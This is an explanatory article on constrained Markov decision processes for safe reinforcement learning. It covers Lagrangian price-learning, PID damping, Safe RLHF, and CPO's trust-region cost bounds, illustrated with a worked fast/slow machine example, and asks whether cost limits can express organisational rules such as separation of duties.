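# Constrained Markov decision processes for safe reinforcement learning, and how far they can express organisational rules

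## Markov decision processes with cost limits, and what an organisational rule is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent still maximises reward but must keep the expected total of one or more costs under fixed ceilings. These limits are usually meant for safety. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage itself, the plant or the people working nearby while learning to assemble a new product.

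Organisations set limits of another sort. A hospital has rules about who may prescribe, how many nurses a ward needs and whose orders staff must follow, and a team of software agents may need similar rules. Some researchers hold that CMDP methods handle such rules poorly. Judging that claim requires understanding what a cost limit bounds.

### States, actions and policies

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which breaks a task into steps. At each step the world is in a state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If the past should affect what happens next, the designer has to include it in the state, for example as a clock or a record of who has already signed a form.

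A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule of conduct: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A stationary policy applies the same probabilities every time a state comes round again, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability in each state on a single action. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards over time and lets later rewards count for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

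The sum inside the brackets is the discounted return, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The expectation averages over the randomness in the starting state, the agent's choices and the environment's responses. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a discounted return of $1/(1-0.9)=10$.

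The training methods also require a measure of how good a particular state or action is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. The advantage is $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$. If it is positive, taking $a$ once and then following $\pi$ gives a higher expected return than following $\pi$ from the start.

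### Adding costs and limits

A CMDP is an MDP with cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. A cost function scores a transition in the same way as the reward does, and it has its own expected discounted total, $J_{C_i}(\pi)$. A policy is feasible if all of these totals lie within their limits, and the task is to find the best feasible policy:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m$$

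Most authors credit the framework to Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), although research on such problems predates it. The book's publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. An organisation, by contrast, has many controllers.

The limit applies to the expected total cost, which is the sum of the costs at each step of a run, averaged over all the runs the policy might produce. It doesn't cap the cost of any one run or step. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) identify seven common ways to write a safety constraint, including this one. Others require the total to stay within the limit with probability 1, or the cost to stay low at every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui say the expected total is popular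 because it has the same algebraic structure as the reward total, so existing tools carry over.

### A worked example

For example, a machine has one state and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$. Running it fast gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1 per step, where the cost could represent wear. Running it slow gives a reward of 4 per step and no cost. The limit on total discounted cost is 2.

With only one state, a stationary policy comes down to one number, the probability $p$ of running fast. Each step then pays $10p+4(1-p)$ on average and costs $p$, and the discounted sum multiplies both by 10:

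$$J=40+60p,\qquad J_C=10p$$

| Policy | Discounted reward | Discounted cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast 20% of the time | 52 | 2 | Yes |
| Always fast | 100 | 10 | No |

Since $10p\le 2$ means $p\le 0.2$, and reward rises with $p$, the best stationary policy runs fast 20% of the time and earns 52. One fast step followed by a return to this policy earns $10+0.9\times 52=56.8$, an advantage of 4.8, so an agent that maximised only reward would run fast more often. The same step has a cost of $1+0.9\times 2=2.8$, which is 0.8 above the policy's own cost of 2. The policy is already at the cost limit, so running fast more often would exceed it.

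Other policies meet the same limit in different ways. Suppose the agent chooses once, at the first step, running fast with probability 0.2, and then repeats that choice at every step. The expected reward is $0.2\times100+0.8\times40=52$ and the expected cost is $0.2\times10=2$, so this policy is feasible and equally good. But one run in five has a cost of 10, five times the limit. The agent could also run fast for two steps and slow from then on, with no randomness, for a cost of 1.9 and a reward of 51.4. The three policies are equal or nearly equal by the CMDP's measure, but someone responsible for the machine might care a great deal which one it used.

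### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

When the model is small and its probabilities are known, nobody needs trial and error to solve it. The trick is to stop searching over policies and search over the time that a policy spends on each state and action. Let $p_t(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent following the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The occupancy measure of the policy is then

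$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the numbers sum to 1, so $x(s,a)$ is a discounted share of time. Write $r(s,a)$ and $c_i(s,a)$ for the average reward and cost of taking $a$ in $s$, and $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$. Then $(1-\gamma)J$ is the sum of $x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs, and the costs work the same way. Reward and costs are now linear in $x$, which turns the CMDP into a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly:

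$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s$$

$$\text{and}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

The equality requires the share of time in a state to match the share that starts there plus the share that flows in from elsewhere. A solution gives the policy $\pi(a|s)=x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof that considering only stationary policies is enough, because any policy, including one that remembers the whole past, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, and therefore the same reward and costs.

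For the machine, the book-keeping condition is $x(\text{fast})+x(\text{slow})=1$, and the cost limit becomes $x(\text{fast})\le 0.1\times 2=0.2$. The maximum of $10x(\text{fast})+4x(\text{slow})$ is 5.2, and dividing by 0.1 gives back 52. The factor $1-\gamma$ on the limit is easy to omit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) and the lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) both scale the occupancy measure but leave the limit unscaled. In this example, that error would give $x(\text{fast})\le 2$, which has no effect because a share of time cannot exceed 1, so the programme would return "always fast".

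The programme has one variable for every pair of state and action, so it soon becomes impractical as the number of states and actions grows. Achiam and colleagues describe exact solution as intractable for large or continuous problems, which is why the rest of the field trains policies from samples.

The 20% also follows from the linear programme. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the deterministic policies. A linear objective always has a best point at a corner, so an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimum. A cost limit cuts off part of the polytope and creates new corners partway along the old edges, where the policy is a mixture of two deterministic ones. In the machine's case, the polytope is just a line from "always slow" to "always fast", and the limit cuts it one fifth of the way along.

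A finite CMDP with $n$ constraints always has an optimal stationary policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* takes this result from Altman's book.

But even a little randomness may be unwelcome. According to the same post, letting a die decide what each customer of a website sees raises questions of accountability. Without randomness, the only stationary policy left to the machine is "always slow", at 40. In general, even checking whether any deterministic stationary policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no one knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

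Another of the post's examples is more directly relevant to rules. An agent starts in a left or a right state, and only the immediate step counts. Besides the reward, the agent has a second score, whose average must not fall below zero. Starting on the right adds 1 to that score. When it starts on the left, the agent can stay put, which earns no reward and leaves the second score unchanged, or move right, which earns reward but takes 1 off the second score. If at least half of all starts are on the right, the agent may move every time it starts on the left. If 80% of starts are on the left, it must stay put in at least three quarters of those starts. What the agent may do on the left therefore depends on how often it starts on the right, because gains in one state can offset losses in the other.

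### Why set a limit when a penalty would do?

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, then maximising the result, cannot single out the 20% policy in the machine example. The agent always runs fast if the penalty is below 6 and always runs slow if it is above 6. At exactly 6, every policy ties, including the infeasible ones. So even the right penalty, called the Lagrange multiplier and learned by the first family of training methods, does not by itself identify the right policy. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show more generally that, for a class of problems that includes CMDPs, no single reward function that stays the same over time can express all of their goals. The result applies to rewards defined on the original states and actions. Adding information to the state, such as the cost accumulated so far, changes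 the problem.

Another, more practical reason is that a penalty may stop working when something else in the reward changes. Suppose the designer chose a penalty of 7, which keeps the machine slow, and the reward for a fast step then rises from 10 to 12. A fast step now earns 5 after the penalty, compared with 4 for a slow step, so the machine runs fast all the time, at five times the permitted cost. Under the cost limit, the best stationary policy would still run fast 20% of the time.

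*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the difficulty of hand-made rewards to this tuning of relative scales, and proposes costs that equal 1 when a named behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. A limit on such a cost caps the share of discounted time in which the behaviour occurs. The machine's cost is already of this kind, so a limit of 2 with $\gamma=0.9$ means "fast in at most 20% of discounted time". To require a behaviour, the designer swaps the 1 and the 0 and limits how often the behaviour is missing.

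The designer still has to choose a number. On the machine, each extra unit of permitted cost adds 6 to the reward until the machine always runs fast, and somebody has to decide how much wear that is worth. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a limit of zero can ruin performance; here it would bring the machine back to 40. A badly chosen cost function does harm under a limit, just as it does under a penalty. Still, a manager can argue with a limit of "no more than one step in five", which is mostly not possible with a penalty of "minus 7 per unit".

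### Five kinds of organisational rule

An organisational rule is a rule about roles and the relations among agents. Five kinds of rule cover much of everyday practice, and a hospital ward has examples of all five.

Some rules are role permissions, such as a rule that only a doctor may prescribe on a ward. Whether an act is proper then depends on who performs it. Other rules set a head count, such as a rule that at least two nurses must be present at all hours. No nurse can satisfy this rule alone, and when it is broken, it may be unclear whose absence broke it.

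Separation of duties prevents one person from doing both of two tasks. For example, the nurse who draws up a dose of morphine may not also sign as the person who checked it. Either act is allowed by itself, but a nurse who does both breaks the rule, even if the acts are an hour apart. Other rules set obligations with a deadline, such as requiring a doctor to see each new patient within four hours of admission. Failing to act breaks this kind of rule, so nobody can identify a breach until the time is up. The last kind of rule gives someone the authority to change other people's duties. If the nurse in charge sends a colleague to another bay, the colleague has to go, but the same instruction from the colleague would bind no one.

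MOISE+, a formal model of agent organisations, has a place for each of these kinds. Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) build on it in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* because they find existing constrained methods too narrow. They write that constrained policy optimisation (CPO, the method of Achiam and colleagues) and shielding, which blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them, "typically focus on safety constraints". Their own framework uses roles and missions to shape what each agent may do and what it gains from doing it.

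Systems that might need such rules already exist. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a language model trained as a small organisation, in which a "CEO" agent can hire specialists and create message channels. All the agents share the same weights and a collective reward, and they learn to use the channels during training. If a designer wanted two of those specialists never to approve their own work, they would have to build the rule into the tools, include it in the reward, or impose it as a constraint.

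The word "typically" describes how people have used CMDPs, but a cost function can score anything that the state and the actions record. If the state includes roles, signatures and the time, and each breach has a cost of 1, then every rule on the ward seems expressible as a limit on cost. The critic can answer that a policy met the machine's limit on average while exceeding it fivefold in one run out of five, and that a ward where nurses check their own morphine twice a year on average has not kept its rule. The dispute is whether limits on expected cost can express rules of this kind, or whether an organisation's rules lose something essential when they are turned into limits on totals.

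## First view: put a learned price on violations

Researchers often use the term "reward shaping" for a fixed penalty on cost. The agent trains on $r-wc$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ the cost and $w$ a weight that the designer picks. The weight is hard to choose because the designer rarely knows what a unit of cost is worth in units of reward. The designer usually has to train an agent, look at what it does and try another weight.

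A weight that suits one task may also fail on the next. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while trying to hold average motor torque below 25%, which would make real motors last longer. With a weight of 0.1, four of the robots used between 13.6% and 16.6%, but the swimmer used 32.8% and the humanoid 28.5%. A weight of 100 reduced the swimmer's torque to 2.4% and its reward to about an eighth of what it earned with no penalty, while the humanoid still used 30.5%.

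Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but adjust its weight during training, so the designer only has to state the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the weight "a learned price of constraint violation" and adds that a standard algorithm needs few code changes to use it.

### From a limit to a price

With a single cost, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

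The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, and the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of excess. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses $\lambda$ to minimise $L$. If the policy is infeasible, the opponent can keep raising $\lambda$ and push $L$ towards minus infinity. If the policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves $J(\pi)$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy.

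Lagrangian methods reverse the order. They set the price first, let the policy respond, and look for the price at which the best response is worth least:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0} D(\lambda),\qquad D(\lambda)=\max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda)$$

This is the dual problem, and methods that adjust the policy (the primal variable) and the price (the dual variable) together go by the name "primal-dual". The reversal is useful because, at a fixed price, $\lambda d$ is a constant. Maximising $L$ then means maximising the expected total of $r-\lambda c$, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can attempt. As for the price, the slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C-d)$, so a step downhill gives

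$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and comes down while there is room to spare. It stops at zero because a negative price would pay the agent for incurring cost. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier and its own update.

### The price on the fast/slow machine

For the machine that runs fast with probability $p$, the reward is $40+60p$, the cost is $10p$ and the limit is 2, so

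$$L=40+2\lambda+10p\,(6-\lambda)$$

As with a fixed penalty, the best response switches from always fast to always slow at $\lambda=6$, so $D(\lambda)$ is $100-8\lambda$ for $\lambda<6$ and $40+2\lambda$ for $\lambda>6$. $D$ is lowest where the two lines meet, so the right value of $\lambda$ is 6. The dual problem's value is $D(6)=52$, the same as that of the best feasible policy.

Finding the policy is harder. Suppose the learner responds fully to each price, the step size is 0.3 and the price starts at 5. The machine runs fast, exceeds the limit by 8, and the price jumps to 7.4. The machine then runs slow for three updates, until the price is down to 5.6. From there the same five updates repeat for ever:

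| Price | Best response | Cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Always fast | 10 | 8.0 |
| 8.0 | Always slow | 0 | 7.4 |
| 7.4 | Always slow | 0 | 6.8 |
| 6.8 | Always slow | 0 | 6.2 |
| 6.2 | Always slow | 0 | 5.6 |

Averaged over the cycle, the cost of 2 and the reward of 52 are exactly right, but none of the five policies achieves both by itself. One has five times the permitted cost, and the other four give up reward unnecessarily. A smaller step size narrows the swing in price, but the machine still alternates between the two extremes.

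The designer could store all five policies and draw one at random at the start of each run, but this meets the limit only on average. For the machine, the designer could also average the policies' probabilities and run it fast 20% of the time. With many states, the average must be weighted by how often each policy visits each state, and there is no simple way to do this with neural networks. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) make the same objection for language models, arguing that the guarantee holds for an average and that nobody can average the parameters of a large model.

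### Zero duality gap

When the price $\lambda$ is set before the policy, $D(\lambda)$ is never below the best feasible reward, but its lowest value might be above it. The difference is the duality gap. CMDPs are not convex in the policy, and nonconvex problems often have a gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that CMDPs have none if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy is strictly inside every limit. For the machine, "always slow" satisfies this condition because its cost is 0 and the limit is 2.

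The proof uses occupancy measures. Any mixture of the occupancy measures of the best policies under two different sets of limits belongs to some policy, whose reward and costs are the same mixture of those two policies' rewards and costs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, so it never becomes steeper as the limits loosen. A straight line touches this function from above at the actual limits, and the slope of that line is the right price. On the machine, the best reward is $40+6d$ for any limit $d$ between 0 and 10, so the slope is 6.

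*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) optimistically concludes from the theorem that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from finding the right multipliers. But the theorem concerns the value of the dual problem and does not supply the policy, since all of the machine's policies score equally at the right multiplier.

The theorem also assumes that the learner can choose any policy, whereas a real learner is limited to those that a neural network or some other formula with adjustable parameters can represent. Paternain and colleagues show that if the formula can match every policy to within an error $\epsilon$, the dual value falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They admit that many networks in use can't do this, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution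 over actions. Their training algorithm also assumes that the learner gets close to the best policy for every value of the Lagrange multipliers.

They tested the last assumption on a grid where an agent could reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap nearly vanished when an exact shortest-path algorithm computed the best response. It shrank more slowly when the agent took a single learning step per price update. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases.

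Uncertainty about the environment can bring the duality gap back. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the policy has to cope with the worst case. The gap is positive in this example but disappears when the range narrows to a single value.

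Slater's condition fails if a designer writes a rule that nobody may ever break as a non-negative cost with a limit of zero, because no policy can then be strictly inside the limit. In the machine example, the duality gap happens to be zero anyway, and any price of 6 or more gives the right answer, "always slow". But because $J_C-0$ is never negative, each breach during training raises the price and the update can never lower it again. The agent may end up avoiding useful actions that carry even a small risk of a breach.

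### Learning the policy and the price together

Solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every value of the multiplier $\lambda$ would take too long, so practical methods update the policy and the multiplier together. Tessler and colleagues did this in reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), an early method for deep reinforcement learning. RCPO's critic, a network that estimates the value of each state using the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$, learns fastest. The policy changes more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest so that the policy has time to respond to each new value.

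RCPO also accepts limits on quantities other than a discounted total, such as average torque. It guides the policy with a discounted cost but adjusts the multiplier using the quantity the designer wants to limit. Tessler and colleagues proved that the method converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the guiding cost is feasible. This means that an agent trained only to reduce this cost must never get stuck above the limit. The assumption seems safe for torque, since a motionless robot uses none, but it is hard to check for a more complicated cost. The proof also doesn't guarantee the best feasible policy.

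In the robot experiments, RCPO kept torque below the 25% limit on three robots and between 25.2% and 26.7% on the others. It was the only setting tested that got the humanoid under the limit. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, RCPO reached a reward of about 1,547 at 26.7% torque, while the fixed weights that met the limit had slightly negative rewards. The learned penalty did harm on the walker, which met the limit without any penalty. With RCPO, the walker's torque rose from 24.6% to 25.2% and its reward fell from 3,364 to 592.

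### Damping the oscillation

Small, simultaneous updates don't remove the swings. If the machine's policy changes gradually, $p$ increases at a rate proportional to $6-\lambda$, and the price $\lambda$ increases at a rate proportional to $p-0.2$. These are the equations of a weight on a frictionless spring. When $p$ rises to 0.2, $\lambda$ is still below 6, so $p$ keeps rising. By the time $\lambda$ reaches 6, $p$ is well above 0.2, and $\lambda$ then stays above 6 until $p$ has fallen well below 0.2.

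Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The usual multiplier update is an integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. Engineers commonly add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast things are changing. The resulting PID controller sets the price to

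$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P(J_C-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\max(0,\,J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}})\big)$$

where $I$ is the running sum of the excess, with a floor at zero, and $J_C^{\text{prev}}$ is the cost at the previous update. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term, and setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the ordinary method. On the machine, the proportional term acts as friction. It raises the price as soon as $p$ passes 0.2, without waiting for the excess to accumulate.

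Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. The ordinary method oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. The proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping reward high. Increasing $K_I$ alone also suppressed them, but the price then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The derivative term removed overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit.

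The designer now has three constants to set, which makes a method that tunes its own penalty somewhat less appealing. Stooke and colleagues chose theirs by hand, though they found that a wide range worked. Their constants also depended on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the right penalty by 10, and the same controller takes longer to reach it. They largely removed this dependence by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's.

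*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. It shows that the ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this method. All its tests are in simulation.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, leave the multiplier's update alone and correct the policy directly. Their method, constraint-sensitive policy optimisation, starts from the shortest step that would bring an infeasible policy back to the limit. If the policy exceeds the limit by $g$, and the cost changes at a rate of $\lVert\nabla g\rVert$ per unit of change in the policy's parameters, that step has a length of about $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. On the machine, "always fast" exceeds the limit by 8 and the cost changes by 10 per unit of $p$, so the step is 0.8, which takes $p$ from 1 to exactly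 0.2. Estimates from samples are noisy, so the method aims to cover only a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance. In effect, it adds a temporary surcharge to the price:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

The extra penalty disappears once the policy is feasible. The same policies therefore satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum in both the original and corrected problems. The convergence proof establishes only an approximate version of those conditions, which a policy can meet without being optimal.

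Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. On the PointGoal navigation task, CSPO achieved a return of 23.8, against 21.8 for an ordinary Lagrangian method and 6.4 for PID control. On the half-cheetah, PID control achieved about 2,798 within the limit and CSPO only 2,008, so the claim that CSPO consistently has the best returns on locomotion tasks is overstated. The researchers used $\alpha=0.85$ for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, although they propose a rule for setting it automatically.

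Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty on the square of the excess. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that this steadied the multiplier and brought policies within the limit sooner. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to a harder problem, in which a neural network learns a separate multiplier for each state. The network can worsen oscillation because it may carry over a high multiplier from a hazardous state to safe states nearby. The paper says instability is a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier, and proves that its own multipliers converge under standard assumptions.

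Theorists have meanwhile looked for guarantees about the final policy (the last iterate), which would make averaging unnecessary. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists several such results since 2022 and develops its own method from dual descent, which adjusts the policy to each price before changing the price. It still describes finding a good randomised policy efficiently as a central challenge.

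### Safe RLHF

Developers of language models face a similar choice of weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well on it. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Annotators ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each one safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

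The cost model scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a score of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead, with an adjustable safety margin, and trained with a learned multiplier. Very safe answers to some prompts can therefore offset a harmful answer to another.

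The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of training. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original. The later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so some of the improvement probably came from better data. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence for the learned multiplier. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the learned multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

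Several later methods keep the two models and change the constraint or the training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that handle images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off as it generates text.

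Pandit and colleagues returned to a fixed penalty but apply it only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. On the machine, this works at any weight above 6. With a weight of 7, running fast 20% of the time is worth 52, always fast is worth $100-7\times 8=44$, and always slow is worth 40. An ordinary fixed penalty fails here because it penalises every fast step, including those the limit allows. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to earlier ones in about 60% of comparisons. However, Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. They stress that every response needs to be safe, but acknowledge that their objective, too, enforces safety only on average.

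Changing the multiplier doesn't correct errors in the cost model, because the multiplier only scales the costs that model assigns. For example, Safe RLHF's cost model rated a reply as unsafe when it told a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith or wait.

### Breaking the limit during training

The main objection to Lagrangian methods is that policies may violate the constraints during training, and Stooke and colleagues concede that they often do. Convergence proofs have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many such policies before the multiplier takes full effect.

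Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, say the Lagrangian method corrects violations after they happen. They prefer a barrier, a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit from below. Their claim that a Lagrangian agent receives no penalty inside the limit is true only while the multiplier is zero. After a breach, the multiplier stays positive for a time, so the agent is still penalised after it returns within the limit. But if the multiplier starts at zero, the agent gets no warning the first time it approaches the limit. The barrier gives that warning, but it also keeps the final policy slightly below the limit, which loses some reward.

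Defenders can reply that breaches during training often harm nobody. A simulated robot can crash a thousand times, and a harmful draft from a language model in training goes to a cost model, not to a user. Designers who want more protection can also aim below the real limit, as *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) does with a small safety margin. On the machine, aiming for a cost of 1.5 would leave some room for error and lower the best reward only modestly, from 52 to 49. But that margin is too small to contain the swings in the worked example, where the cost reached 10. A robot arm that learns beside people on a factory floor needs a method that controls the cost of each new policy before the arm tries it.

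## Second view: keep every policy update close to the limit

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep agents safe during learning by making each new policy feasible, or nearly feasible. CPO predicts each candidate policy's cost from data already collected with the current policy, and rules out any candidate whose predicted cost exceeds the limit.

Such predictions work only for policies that resemble the current one, so CPO also confines each update to a trust region around it. Suppose the machine whose best policy runs fast 20% of the time currently runs fast 10% of the time. With the trust region size that Achiam and colleagues used, CPO would raise this to about 14.5%, then to 19.7%, then to 20%, and stop there, without the swings that the learned Lagrange multiplier produced.

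### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The prediction starts from an identity that Achiam and colleagues took from earlier work by Sham Kakade and John Langford. For a current policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $A_C^\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage, computed for cost instead of reward, and $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the new policy's discounted share of time in state $s$. The identity therefore adds up the extra cost of the new policy's actions relative to the old policy.

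When the machine runs fast 10% of the time, its total cost is 1. A fast step has a cost advantage of 0.9, and a slow step has a cost advantage of $-0.1$. If the new policy runs fast 20% of the time, the average advantage is $0.2\times0.9-0.8\times0.1=0.1$. Dividing by $1-\gamma=0.1$ gives an increase of 1, which correctly puts the new cost at 2.

The difficulty is $d^{\pi'}$, because nobody knows which states the new policy will visit until it runs. CPO uses the old policy's states instead:

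$$\hat J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The surrogate cost uses the states visited by the old policy $\pi$ but the actions of the new policy $\pi'$. The learner knows how likely each action is under both policies, so it can reweight the recorded actions by $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$.

The surrogate is exact with only one state, but it can fail with two. Suppose a fast step leaves the machine hot for the next step, and wear occurs only when the machine runs fast while hot. The machine starts cool and runs fast with the same probability $p$ in both states, so its true cost is $9p^2$. If $p$ is currently 0.3 and the limit is 2, the predictions are as follows.

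| New probability of running fast | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no change) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.25 |

The surrogate accounts for the extra fast steps but not for the machine being hot more often as a result. At $p=0.5$ the predicted cost is within the limit, but the true cost is over it. The error falls quickly as the policy update gets smaller, from 0.36 for an update of 0.2 to 0.09 for an update of 0.1.

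### Bounding the error

Achiam and colleagues bounded the error in two stages. The first uses the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any one state:

$$\varepsilon=\max_s\big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]\big|$$

The surrogate's error is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the total change in the share of time the policy spends in each state.

The second stage limits that change. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two policies in a state is half the sum of the differences between their action probabilities, so it is 0.2 when the machine goes from 30% fast to 50%. The shares of time change by at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of this distance over the states that the old policy visits. Putting the stages together gives

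$$J_C(\pi')\le \hat J_C(\pi')+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]$$

The denominator is squared because a change in behaviour affects which states the agent visits for roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the cost adds up over about as many steps again.

Earlier bounds of this type depended on the largest distance in any state, which is hard to estimate from samples. An average over visited states is much easier to estimate, and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a popular method without cost limits, already restricted this average in practice.

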